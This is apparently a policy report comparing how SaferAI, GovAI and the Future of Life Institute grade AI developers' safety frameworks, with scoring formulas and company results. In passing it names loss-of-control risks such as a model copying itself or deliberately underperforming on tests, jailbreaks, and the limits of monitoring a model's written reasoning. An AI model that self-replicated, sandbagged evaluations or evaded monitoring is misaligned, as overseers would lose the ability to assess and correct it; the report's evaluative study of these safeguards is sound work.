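| Risk analysis and evaluation | Setting a risk tolerance 35%; turning it into thresholds 65% | 15 |
| Risk treatment | Safeguards 50%; monitoring 50% | 21 |
| Risk governance | Decision-making 25%; advice and challenge 20%; audit 20%; oversight 20%; culture 10%; transparency 5% | 20 |

SaferAI chose the weights based on how important it thought each criterion was. The dimensions count equally but contain different numbers of criteria, and the weights within them vary, so some criteria affect the score far more than others. Covering the main risks in the literature is worth up to 5 points out of 100 (0.25 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.05), while a promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports is worth less than 0.2 points.

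Every criterion has a checklist. Criterion 2.1.1.1, for example, reads "Risk tolerance is at least qualitatively defined for all risks". To satisfy it, a developer must state "the maximum amount of risk the company is willing to accept" for each type of risk, though it can use the same limit for all of them. The checklist gives economic damage as a possible measure for cyber risks and deaths for chemical and biological ones. The tolerance "may be qualitative", such as a scenario.

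OpenAI got 50% on this criterion. Under its framework, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars, but OpenAI doesn't state that this is the limit of what it will accept. Amazon got 25% because it referred to "severe public safety risks" without explaining which outcomes it meant.

At least one requirement in the checklists is disputed. To get a high mark on the justification of its threshold pairs, a developer must not judge its safeguards by how much risk other companies accept. OpenAI lost marks here because it may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. Stelling and colleagues are concerned that such clauses let the whole industry gradually lower its standards, since each company's baseline depends on the others. The Frontier Model Forum has pointed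 out, however, that a developer with fixed thresholds could be at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards.

### How the assessors give marks

Each criterion gets one of seven marks:

| Mark | What the framework contains |
|---|---|
| 0% | No mention of the subject |
| 10% | A bare reference with almost no detail |
| 25% | Some information, but sparse and underdeveloped |
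| 50% | A structured approach with important gaps |
| 75% | Substantial detail with minor gaps |
| 90% | Comprehensive detail, including unusual cases |
| 100% | The highest possible standard |

The steps are smaller at the ends of the scale because Stelling and colleagues cared more about separating no mention of a criterion from a passing mention than about making fine distinctions in the middle. But when they average the scores, a rise from 50% to 75% counts two and a half times as much as a rise from 0% to 10%.

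Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than discretionary ones ("we may consider"). Google DeepMind committed to updating its safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, in the second version of its framework. In the third, it wrote that they "may be updated if deemed necessary", and its score for monitoring its safeguards fell.

Stelling and colleagues justify this rule by arguing that a framework is partly meant to let outsiders examine a company's plans before a danger arises. Other industries could improve their safety practices by learning from accidents, but some harms from AI might be irreversible. Stelling and colleagues recognise that a developer that doesn't yet know which safeguards will work may have good reason to keep its options open. Under this rule, however, the developer loses marks for saying so.

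Outside verification can make up for missing detail. For security measures, the assessors give one mark for how precisely the developer defines the measures, another for proof that they are sufficient, and another for verification by a third party. The score for the area is the larger of two numbers:

0.6 × definition + 0.4 × proof, or third-party verification

A developer that kept its security measures secret, and got 0% for definition and proof, could therefore still score 90% by committing to a rigorous independent process for verifying them. This seems sensible, since a detailed public description might help an attacker. The same rule applies to safeguards against misuse. The rule has made no difference so far, because none of the twelve developers got a higher mark for third-party verification than for definition and proof combined.

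The assessors read only the frameworks, so a developer gets no credit for a good practice that it describes elsewhere. For its first ratings, in 2024, SaferAI used all public documents, including research papers and the reports that developers publish with new models. Stelling and colleagues stopped using these other documents for three reasons. A framework is a lasting commitment, whereas a report on one model may describe something the company did once. Large companies publish more, which could give them an unfair advantage. And model reports vary so much in depth, even within one company, that it's hard to compare them consistently.

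This restriction does not quite fit the scale, because the full wording of the higher marks refers to implementation that "appears complete, robust, and mature", which a policy document alone can rarely show.

One researcher gave the first marks for risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, and risk treatment, and another did the same for governance. Two more then reviewed all the marks to check that the reasoning was sound and the standard was the same for every developer. The team continued until few disagreements remained. Stelling and colleagues published their reasoning for each of the 780 marks (twelve frameworks on 65 criteria), along with any relevant quotations and, in many cases, suggestions for improvement. The explanations come to more than 100,000 words, for about 100 pages of frameworks. A reader who disagrees with a mark can look up the passage behind it and recalculate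 the total.

### Working out a score

OpenAI's score for risk identification comes from nine marks. The table also shows the best mark any developer received on each criterion. Each weight is the criterion's share of the dimension.

| Criterion | Weight | OpenAI | Best mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers the main known risks | 20% | 75% | 75% |
| Justifies leaving risks out | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Searches internally for unknown risks | 14% | 0% | 10% |
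| Has outsiders search for unknown risks | 6% | 0% | 10% |
| Publishes risk models | 16% | 25% | 50% |
| Defines its modelling method | 11.2% | 10% | 50% |
| Feeds red-teaming results into its risk models | 2.4% | 0% | 10% |
| Gives priority to severe and probable risks | 2.4% | 10% | 75% |
| Has third parties validate its risk models | 8% | 25% | 50% |

The two criteria on known risks average 62.5%. OpenAI got nothing for unknown risks, and its five marks on risk modelling combine to 18.4%. Known risks and risk modelling each make up 40% of the dimension, and unknown risks the other 20%:

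0.4 × 62.5 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 18.4 ≈ 32%

OpenAI scored 28%, 38% and 35% in the other three dimensions. The average of the four is 33%, which is its overall score.

The peer ceiling uses the same weights but takes the best mark from any developer on every criterion. It is the score of an imaginary framework made up of the best existing parts. For risk identification, this framework could combine OpenAI's list of risks with Meta's modelling method and Cohere's way of setting priorities:

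0.4 × 62.5 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.4 × 49.1 ≈ 47%

OpenAI scored 32% in this dimension, the highest of any real framework. The peer ceiling across all four dimensions is 54%, the average of 47%, 39%, 54% and 75%.

Stelling and colleagues infer that low scores may come from developers' choices more than from limits on what is feasible, because at least one company has already published each of the provisions. Their argument is most convincing for governance, where developers could copy committees and audit arrangements that other industries have used for decades. It's less convincing where the best provision is a promise that the company may never have to keep. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top mark went to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues regard as leading in capability (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). A company with weaker models can more easily promise strict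 precautions for dangerous ones.

The peer ceiling is probably also a little too high. If the assessors were sometimes too generous and sometimes too harsh, the highest of twelve marks tends to be one that was too generous.

### The overall scores

| Developer | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
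| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
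| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Peer ceiling | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

No developer reached 50% in any dimension. G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, came third, although SaferAI helped write its framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose.

Anthropic's 34% is an average of mostly partial marks, not the share of criteria it fully met. The only 100% among the 780 marks went to Anthropic, for stating how often it would evaluate its models. Stelling and colleagues describe their benchmark as aspirational and set no pass mark, so 34% isn't a failing grade in the ordinary sense. They also didn't apply the criteria to an airline, a bank or a nuclear operator, so it's unclear whether a good safety policy from one of those industries would score 60% or 95%.

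The assessors look at whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is wise. A developer can therefore get a high mark for a clearly defined capability threshold that is much too lenient, so the score isn't an estimate of danger either.

Anthropic's 34% shows that its published text lacked much of what SaferAI wanted to see but was far more specific than most of the other companies' texts. SaferAI assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. Anthropic released version 3 in February 2026, after the assessment period had closed, so the score describes a document the company no longer uses.

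Similar totals can also hide large differences between companies. Anthropic and OpenAI are one point apart overall, but Anthropic is 14 points ahead on governance and OpenAI is 7 points ahead on risk analysis and evaluation. Someone who cares mainly about who can stop a release would read the table differently from someone who cares about how a company sets its thresholds.

### The price of leaving out numbers

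Five of the 65 criteria are specifically about numbers. Two cover the risk tolerance, one covers KRI thresholds, and two cover KCI thresholds for security and for safeguards against misuse. Together they carry about 34% of the weight in risk analysis and evaluation. A developer that described its tolerance and all its thresholds perfectly in words but without numbers, and got full marks on everything else, would score at most about 66% in that dimension and 91% overall.

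ISO 31000 has no such cap. It allows an organisation to analyse risk qualitatively, quantitatively or both ways, depending on the circumstances and purpose. A developer with a careful qualitative framework could therefore follow ISO 31000 and still lose marks with SaferAI.

The assessors apply the word "quantitative" fairly loosely. Google DeepMind got 50% for quantitative security thresholds because it referred to security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. These levels are numbered, but they classify how hard a model is for different kinds of attacker to steal and don't give a probability of theft. Amazon got 25% for quantitative KRI thresholds because it uses controlled trials to measure how much a model helps people carry out an attack, even though it hasn't stated how much help would be too much.

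The best argument for separate criteria for numbers is that a number can be shown to be wrong. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* gives the example of a forecast that damages will rise tenfold. If the yearly figures show no increase, the analysts know they have to revise their model. A forecast that damages will rise "significantly" is much harder to disprove, so they learn less from it.

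But a number is only as reliable as the model that produced it. Given what Campos and colleagues concede about current methods, a developer that published a precise tolerance and precise thresholds today might be making its guesses look accurate. Stelling and colleagues would probably still score it higher than a developer that explained in words why it could not yet produce reliable figures.

This design choice explains little of the industry's low scores. The five criteria are together worth fewer than 9 points out of 100, and even Anthropic fell 66 points short of 100.

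## Other ways of grading the same frameworks

A precise framework could score well on many of SaferAI's 65 criteria without keeping risk low. Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) designed a rubric for judging whether a framework would work and whether the developer would follow it. SaferAI's own staff do all of its grading, while the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, uses outside experts.

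### The GovAI rubric

Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, proposed seven criteria and 21 indicators that make the criteria more concrete. Only four companies had published frameworks at the time. The researchers thought regulators might one day have to assess frameworks and should start building the skills early. They also hoped public grades would lead companies to compete on safety. They thought governments should ultimately decide whether a framework is adequate, because companies should not "grade their own homework".

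The criteria fall into three categories. Effectiveness covers whether the framework would keep risk acceptable if the developer followed it. Adherence covers whether the developer will follow it, and assurance covers whether outsiders can check both.

| Category | Criterion | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Credibility | Causal pathways; empirical evidence; expert opinion |
| Effectiveness | Robustness | Safety margins; redundancies; stress testing; revisions |
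| Adherence | Feasibility | Difficulty of the commitments; developer's competence; resources committed |
| Adherence | Compliance | Ownership; incentives; monitoring; oversight |
| Adherence | Empowerment | Access to resources; autonomy |
| Assurance | Transparency | Clarity; comprehensiveness; rationales |
| Assurance | External scrutiny | Expert review; audits of implementation |

To grade credibility, a grader traces the steps by which a developer's promise would lower risk. If a developer promises to put a filter on any model that could help a novice make a pathogen, the developer's tests have to detect that ability, its managers have to act on the result, and the filter has to stop the people who would misuse the model. The grader then looks for evidence for each step, such as controlled experiments, and for agreement among experts. Alaga and colleagues treat expert opinion as the weaker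 indicator because experts can be biased, but they acknowledge that scientific evidence will often not exist yet.

Robustness is whether the plan still works if one of its steps fails. The developer could switch on the filter before the model reaches the threshold, monitor accounts in case people get past the filter, and pay outsiders to look for flaws in the plan. Each measure adds some burden, so graders should also consider whether the gain in safety justifies it.

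The rubric differs most from SaferAI's method on credibility, because a precise threshold that is much too lenient should get a low grade. Following current best practice is not enough either. Alaga and colleagues say the ideal framework might rule out training any frontier model until someone can formally verify that it is safe.

A promise like that would probably get a poor grade for feasibility, because nobody knows how to verify a large language model in this way. With separate grades for credibility and feasibility, a reader can see that the developer has promised something good that it can't deliver.

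Compliance and empowerment are about the staff who carry out the framework. To get a good grade, the developer needs to assign them clear duties, reward them for complying, and have someone else check their work. It also needs to give them enough time, money and information, and protect them from colleagues with competing interests, such as the product team. Much of this resembles the accountability and monitoring that regulators require in an aviation safety management system.

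### Six grades and three ways to give them

Each criterion gets a grade from A to F that combines three judgements. For an A, the framework must fully satisfy the criterion, leave only marginal room for improvement, and show effort clearly in proportion to the stakes. These judgements can conflict. A developer might work very hard on a problem that no one has solved, and its framework would still leave a lot of room for improvement. The grader would then have to decide which judgement matters most.

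Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways to apply the rubric. A survey probably takes the fewest resources. Independent experts, ideally more than 20, grade every criterion and explain their grades. The organisers then report the average grade for each criterion, and can also report how widely the grades varied.

In a Delphi study, the experts also hold a workshop to discuss an anonymous summary of each other's reasoning before they settle their grades, though they don't have to agree. The discussion may expose weak arguments, but it takes much more time, and some may follow the most prominent expert instead of the best argument.

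The third way is an audit, in which auditors apply the rubric with access to confidential documents, key staff and the company's offices. Alaga and colleagues consider this particularly useful for grading credibility, feasibility, compliance and empowerment, which make up more than half of the criteria. A published framework rarely reveals the safety team's budget or how often product managers overrule the team, so experts who have read only the text would have to guess. But an audit depends on the company's cooperation, and the auditors would probably have to sign non-disclosure agreements.

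Most of the limitations that Alaga and colleagues list come from how general the criteria are. Graders can tell a developer that its framework isn't robust, but the rubric contains no sample commitments to show what would be better. Graders may also disagree about what counts as robust, especially when choosing between the middle grades. Few people have the expertise to do the grading, and the criteria probably leave out something important. Alaga and colleagues invited others to develop indicators that are easier to assess, and SaferAI's checklists are closer to such indicators than the rubric's criteria are.

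The remaining limitation is the lack of weights. Take a framework that gets an F for both credibility and robustness and an A for everything else. Alaga and colleagues write that it "would not be praiseworthy". But if an A counts as 4 points and an F as 0, as in American schools, its average is

(5 × 4 + 2 × 0) / 7 ≈ 2.86

This is a B-. They therefore advise against a single overall grade. For anyone who needs one anyway, they suggest multiplying the categories:

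(weight 1 × effectiveness) × (weight 2 × adherence) × (weight 3 × assurance)

A framework with no points for effectiveness now gets zero overall, which seems right. But the weights don't affect the ranking, because they multiply every framework's score by the same number. To make effectiveness count for more, the formula would have to raise it to a power.

Alaga and colleagues illustrated their rubric with five hypothetical frameworks and did not grade any real ones. SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute have since graded real frameworks. Neither uses GovAI's seven criteria, though the institute's procedure is fairly close to the survey Alaga and colleagues described.

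### The AI Safety Index

The Summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. Its 37 indicators are grouped into six domains, only one of which, with four indicators, covers the frameworks. The other domains are risk assessment (the tests companies have run), current harms, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

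The institute chose companies mainly by how capable their models are, and wanted at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. SaferAI assessed companies that had published a framework. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI appear in both comparisons. The other four companies in the index are Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai (Zhipu AI), none of which has its own framework.

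The institute's staff collected company documents, research papers, news reports and the results of safety benchmarks. They also sent all nine companies a 35-question survey, which five answered. They arranged the evidence in grading sheets for seven outside reviewers. The reviewers included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley; Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing; and Sneha Revanur, founder of the youth-led advocacy group Encode.

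Each reviewer graded only the domains in their area of expertise and gave each company one letter per domain. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F, and averaged them. The overall grade is the average of the six domain scores.

The institute appears to round down when it converts the averages back into letters. Anthropic's overall average of 2.66 was just short of the 2.7 needed for a B-, so it became a C+, which starts at 2.3. The institute publishes only letters for the separate domains, so a reader can't tell whether OpenAI's C+ for its framework was nearly a B- or barely a C+.

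The overall grade also depends a little on a company's attitude to the Future of Life Institute. One indicator under information sharing records whether the company answered the institute's survey. Another records whether it endorsed the institute's October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe. Neither indicator belongs to the frameworks domain, so the domain grade is easier to compare with SaferAI's scores than the overall grade is.

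### What SaferAI supplied

The four indicators in the frameworks domain deliberately have the same names as SaferAI's four dimensions, although SaferAI's role has varied between editions.

For Summer 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a sheet with percentage scores for five companies. SaferAI's name isn't on it, but it is almost certainly an earlier version of SaferAI's work, because its weights for risk identification exactly match those in SaferAI's later assessment. The sheet has five criteria for the search for unknown risks, which is three more than the later assessment.

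In the Winter 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute said it used SaferAI's indicators but left all scoring to its own reviewers. Elsewhere in that edition, it credited SaferAI with conducting the analysis for this domain, so the division of labour wasn't entirely clear. It was clearer by Summer 2026, when SaferAI provided the indicators and the evidence behind its own assessment, the institute drew on both for its grading sheets, and the reviewers gave the grades.

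The index is therefore more a second check of the grades than of the benchmark. If SaferAI and the institute's reviewers both conclude that developers need measurable thresholds, this is partly because both used a benchmark that requires them. One of the reviewers, Robert Trager, also directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which led Ziosi and colleagues' unscored comparison with ISO standards.

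### Inside the grading sheets

The Future of Life Institute divides the four indicators in its sheets for this domain into 13 rows, which correspond to the 13 areas in SaferAI's assessment, such as risk modelling, audit and oversight. Each row summarises what each company has promised, usually with page references, and lists the relevant provisions of the EU's Code of Practice and of state laws in California, New York and Illinois. The institute tells reviewers that these provisions are context, not an official rubric. It also explains how Chinese regulation works, since companies in China may have less reason to publish voluntary commitments.

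The sheets cover newer documents than the ones Stelling and colleagues scored. For Anthropic, the reviewers had version 3.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, from April 2026, instead of version 2.2. They also had Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which deals with legal requirements. Meta had also issued a new framework in April 2026. Differences between the two sets of results could therefore come from changes in the documents as well as from the method.

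The reviewers also saw evidence from outside the frameworks. The sheet's row on safety culture records that Google DeepMind's framework mentions no internal channel for reporting problems, but that the company shared its whistleblowing policy in the survey. The index's reviewers could decide whether to count that survey answer, which SaferAI's assessors would have ignored.

The institute gave them this scale:

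| Grade | Description, abridged |
|---|---|
| A | Comprehensive, with clear risk identification, modelling, thresholds, safeguards and governance |
| B | Covers the key areas, with defined thresholds and oversight; minor gaps |
| C | Outlines risks and safeguards but lacks clear thresholds or detail on governance |
| D | Vague on risks and safeguards; poorly defined governance |
| F | No credible framework |

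Each reviewer decides how much each indicator counts. Suppose two reviewers agree that a company deserves a B for risk identification, a C for analysis, a B for treatment and an F for governance. If one weights the four equally, the result is 2.0, a C, but if the other gives governance half the weight and splits the rest equally, it is about 1.3, a D+. Reviewers write down only the final letter, so nobody else can see how they weighted the indicators unless they explain it in a comment.

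This discretion is useful when a reviewer thinks that nothing in a framework matters if the chief executive can ignore it. The reviewer can then give a low grade, whereas SaferAI's weights would let good marks elsewhere make up for the problem. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that the discretion also makes the grades less consistent.

### The grades for frameworks

| Company | Grade | What the reviewers or the institute singled out |
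|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | The most detailed definitions, thresholds and threat modelling |
| OpenAI | C+ | Leaders can override the internal safety advisory group |
| Google DeepMind | C | Sound security levels, but unclear who makes decisions |
| Meta | C- | Strong threat modelling, but weak on chemical and biological risks |
| xAI | D | Some useful thresholds, but no defined decision-maker |
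| Z.ai | D- | No framework; has a dedicated safety team |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | No framework; has a dedicated safety team |
| DeepSeek | F | No framework |
| Mistral | F | No framework |

The reviewers also considered whether promises would last. One criticised Anthropic for weakening its commitment to pause development, although Anthropic still got the highest grade.

The four companies without a credible framework got D- grades, although the scale reserves an F for such companies. According to the Future of Life Institute, they got some credit for signing more general safety commitments. Mistral had signed the commitments from the Seoul summit. The three Chinese companies had signed a set published by a research institute under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which includes appointing a leader responsible for AI safety. The grading sheets label these commitments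 as for reference only, but some reviewers evidently counted them. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a little more credit for their safety teams.

The final grade is an average of the reviewers' grades. If four reviewers graded Z.ai and all applied the scale strictly, its average would be 0. If three of them instead gave it a D for its commitments and its team, the average would be 0.75, which is enough for a D-. DeepSeek had signed the same commitments and got an F, but the gap between the two companies may be small, since an F covers any average below 0.7.

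A D- thus describes a company's safety arrangements more generally, not the quality of a framework. This makes the bottom of the scale hard to interpret. xAI wrote a framework with numerical thresholds and scored just one step above two companies that had not written one.

The institute publishes the full grading sheets and selected comments from the reviewers, but keeps their individual grades confidential. Readers can check the evidence and, to some extent, the reasoning, but they can't recalculate a grade or see how far the reviewers disagreed. Alaga and colleagues thought a survey report could show the extent of disagreement.

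### Two earlier efforts

SaferAI published its first ratings in October 2024. It scored companies' risk management from 0 (non-existent) to 5, and considered anything above 4 strong. Anthropic scored highest of the six companies with 2.2, which SaferAI called "moderate", according to TIME's *Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Says* (Chow, 2024). SaferAI rated OpenAI and Google DeepMind "weak" and Meta and Mistral "very weak", and gave xAI a 0.

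Meta, Mistral and xAI had not published frameworks at the time, but SaferAI could still rate them because it was grading risk management in general, not only frameworks. It used three dimensions: risk identification, risk tolerance and analysis, and risk mitigation. It left out governance because good governance improves everything else, so a separate score might have counted the same strengths twice. SaferAI's later ratings added governance as a fourth dimension and used narrower evidence. Because of these changes, Anthropic's drop from 2.2 out of 5, or 44%, to 34% doesn't mean that its risk management got worse.

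Zach Stein-Perlman's project AI Lab Watch evaluated what leading companies were doing overall to avert catastrophic risks from AI, not only their frameworks. Stein-Perlman last updated it in September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute, which still uses the project's record of technical safety research. The institute adds newer papers and companies that Stein-Perlman did not cover, and uses the result in the existential safety domain but not in the framework grades.

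### The main designs side by side

| Design | Benchmark | Evidence | Graders | Weights | Published reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziosi and colleagues | ISO and related standards | Five frameworks | None; the team describes gaps in prose | None | A memo with examples |
| Alaga and colleagues (proposal) | Seven criteria for effectiveness, adherence and assurance | Public documents, or confidential ones in an audit | Outside experts or auditors | None; a separate grade for each criterion | Recommended: average grades, with reasons and spread |
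| Stelling and colleagues | SaferAI's own account of good risk management | Twelve frameworks and nothing else | Four SaferAI researchers | Fixed and public | An explanation of every mark |
| Future of Life Institute (frameworks domain) | SaferAI's four dimensions | Frameworks, survey answers and other public information | Outside experts from a panel of seven | Each reviewer's own | Full evidence sheets and selected comments, but no individual grades |

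## Which steps of the risk process are missing

Stelling and colleagues found gaps at every step of the risk process. Several developers describe their tests or security measures in detail, but none states both the likelihood and the severity of harm it would accept, or shows that its safeguards would keep risk below such a limit. The table lists the main gaps in the order of the process. Rows with an asterisk combine several criteria. The scores apply to the framework versions SaferAI assessed.

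| What SaferAI looked for | Range of scores | Developers at 10% or less | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A search for unknown risks before release* | 0–10% | 12 | Amazon |
| Published risk models | 0–50% | 6 | Meta, xAI |
| A risk tolerance, at least in words | 10–75% | 4 | Meta |
| A tolerance stated as probability times severity | 0% | 12 | None |
| Public or regulators' input on the tolerance | 0–10% | 12 | Google DeepMind |
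| Quantitative capability thresholds | 0–25% | 8 | Amazon, Anthropic, Magic, OpenAI |
| Quantitative thresholds for safeguards against misuse | 0–10% | 12 | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| A demonstration that pairs of thresholds keep risk below the tolerance | 0–50% | 6 | Google DeepMind |
| Measures against loss of control* | 0–30% | 9 | OpenAI |
| Monitoring for new risks after release* | 0–63% | 9 | Meta |
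| A promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings | 0% | 12 | None |

### Finding risks

Google DeepMind and OpenAI scored highest for covering known risks, at 75% each. Google DeepMind is the only developer to cover all four areas SaferAI suggests: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. OpenAI divides loss of control into smaller risks, such as a model copying itself or deliberately doing badly on tests. Nine developers scored 10% or less for explaining why they left other risks out. Cohere did explain that it excluded nuclear weapons and self-replicating models because research on them is still immature, but it didn't say what evidence would lead it to include them.

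The developers scored much lower on searching for risks that aren't on their lists. To score well, a developer must commit to such a search before releasing a model, and specify the time, access and expertise the searchers will have. Nine developers scored 0%. Amazon and G42 hint that red-teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA may test for "emerging risks". Ziosi and colleagues found much the same gap in their comparison with ISO standards.

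Chemical engineers look for unlisted dangers with hazard and operability studies. They go through the plans of a plant section by section and ask what would happen with no flow, too much flow or flow in the wrong direction. By doing this, they consider failures that nobody had thought of. AI developers need something similar because a model can become dangerous in ways that a fixed set of tests doesn't cover. For example, a new model that can take in much more text at once may manage tasks that earlier models couldn't, and its risks may change.

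Developers could commit to more than they do. An early version of OpenAI's framework provided for a workstream to identify new categories of risk, and Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming in 2022.

Once a developer has found a risk, it needs a risk model that traces the steps from a capability to harm. Nuclear engineers use such models to find the steps where extra protection would help most. xAI describes five steps by which someone could use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon. Stelling and colleagues consider this the only real risk model in any of the frameworks. Meta publishes a threat scenario for each outcome it wants to prevent but withholds the individual steps, partly for security reasons. Eight developers scored 0% for defining how they build their risk models.

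No developer publishes the probability and severity of its scenarios. Cohere comes closest to setting priorities openly, rating the likelihood and severity of various harms from low to very high. NVIDIA multiplies likelihood, severity and observability, but apparently doesn't apply this formula to particular scenarios.

### Deciding how much risk to accept

Meta got 75% for describing its tolerance in words, because it lists six catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams. xAI got 50% for giving figures for misuse: more than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. These figures would become a tolerance if xAI added a probability, such as 1 in 10,000 per year. Without one, readers can't tell whether xAI would release a model with a 1% chance of causing such an event.

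Google DeepMind scored only 10%. It links its thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the phrase, and it sets no acceptance criteria for misalignment because it regards its misalignment thresholds as exploratory.

No developer documents a proper process for setting its risk tolerance. On consulting the public or regulators, Google DeepMind scored 10% for drawing on research and industry forums, and the other eleven scored 0%. All twelve scored 0% on justifying any departure from the norms of other industries. Aircraft manufacturers must meet limits set by regulators, whereas an AI developer that sets its own limit also profits from the releases that the limit might prevent.

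A developer that states no risk tolerance still accepts some level of risk whenever it releases a model. Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders then have to guess that level from the developer's choice of safeguards.

### Thresholds for capabilities and safeguards

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each got 50% for describing capability thresholds in words. Numerical thresholds are rarer. Magic, which makes coding models, uses a score of 50% on a public coding benchmark, LiveCodeBench, to trigger its commitments. Anyone with access to the model could check this, but a coding score is only loosely related to the risk of a cyberattack or a biological weapon. One of OpenAI's thresholds for AI self-improvement is more closely related to the danger. A model reaches it by producing a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeping up that pace for several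 months, so the threshold is met only after the developer has had months of very fast progress.

Risk can also rise while a model stays the same, for example if criminals find better ways to use it. Google DeepMind scored 50% for monitoring such changes because it considers information from outside its model tests. Meta scored 25% because it notes that falling costs could make misuse easier. The other ten scored 10% or less.

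Developers set clearer thresholds for security than for other safeguards. G42 got 90% for describing which attackers its security should keep out at each level. Google DeepMind got 75% for its descriptions, on top of the 50% for its reference to RAND's security levels. It also explains why certain capabilities need stronger security. For example, someone who stole a model that could speed up AI research might use it to build more powerful models. OpenAI got 10% because it doesn't state how much security would be enough.

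OpenAI did best on safeguards against misuse, scoring 75% for its descriptions of them. It has separate aims for resisting jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals), detecting harmful use and limiting access to trusted users. But no developer scored more than 10% for quantitative thresholds for these safeguards. Stelling and colleagues suggest, for instance, a threshold of fewer than 1% of jailbreak attempts succeeding. A developer could fail a test like this, just as an aircraft system can exceed its permitted failure rate.

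No developer shows in advance that its pairs of thresholds would keep residual risk below a tolerance. Google DeepMind got the highest mark on this, 50%, because it gives reasons for the security levels it chose, but it doesn't show that those levels are sufficient. Anthropic got 10%, although it is among the leaders on describing capability thresholds.

### Safeguards and evidence that they work

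Amazon's security measures are among the best parts of any framework. Amazon describes them in nearly three pages, names specific encryption standards, and uses formal methods (mathematical proofs that software behaves as intended) for some critical components. It scored 90% for defining the measures and 50% for evidence that they are sufficient, which gives 74% for the area. xAI and Naver scored 0% because they give no detail about theirs.

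Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind share the highest score for measures against misuse, which is only 40%. Amazon got 25%. Stelling and colleagues think these scores are low because security teams can draw on decades of work in cybersecurity, while those trying to prevent the misuse of language models have no such precedent. No developer got more than 25% for showing in advance that its misuse safeguards are sufficient. A developer could show this by running experiments to find out how much training a model needs before it resists 99.9% of jailbreak attempts.

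Measures against loss of control are the weakest part of risk treatment, with a median score of 6%. OpenAI got 30%, partly for listing conditions that would make a misaligned model acceptable, such as the model being unable to carry out tasks on its own. OpenAI doesn't explain how it would establish that a model meets these goals. Anthropic and Google DeepMind describe research they intend to do or are already doing. To score well, they would also need to estimate when models will become dangerous enough to need an assurance process and set technical milestones for having one ready by then.

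A developer also needs to state the assumptions behind its assurance process. For example, monitoring a model by reading the reasoning it writes before answering works only if that reasoning reflects how the model reaches its decisions. Google DeepMind scored 50% for recognising that such assumptions matter, and ten developers scored 10% or less. In nuclear power, operators have to justify their safety assumptions before they start a reactor. A developer that waits for a model to become dangerous before working out its assumptions may not have time to test them.

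### Testing before and after release

Anthropic scored 100% for committing to test its models at fixed intervals and after set increases in the computing power used for training. Naver scored 90% for testing every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. Seven developers scored 10% or less.

OpenAI got the highest score, 90%, for elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do. A casual test may miss abilities that a determined attacker would find by giving the model better tools or training it to stop refusing. OpenAI describes several ways to prevent this, but got 0% for how often it tests, so its thorough tests might come too late. Naver has a good testing schedule but got 0% for elicitation, so a model could pass its tests every three months only because the testers didn't try hard enough.

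Most developers commit to little monitoring for new risks after release, whereas drug regulators collect reports of side effects after they approve a medicine because trials are usually too small to reveal the rare ones. Meta comes closest among developers, with a process for designing tests for any new threats that its expert workshops identify. It also allows for "entirely novel risk domains". Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 63% in this area, but objected that it commits to updating its threat scenarios only when a model can carry out one of them from start to finish. A less capable model could still help people cause harm in a new way.

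No developer promises to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference, so a developer could invite independent testers and then remove their most worrying findings. In finance, a company can't rewrite its external auditor's opinion before investors see it.

### One cyberattack in Meta's framework

Meta scored highest on risk modelling, so its framework is a good example of how far a developer can get in using a risk scenario to reach a decision. One outcome Meta wants to prevent is an automated attack on a large company whose network follows the best security practices.

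| Step | What Meta provides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | A model breaks into a well-protected corporate network without human help | The amount of damage |
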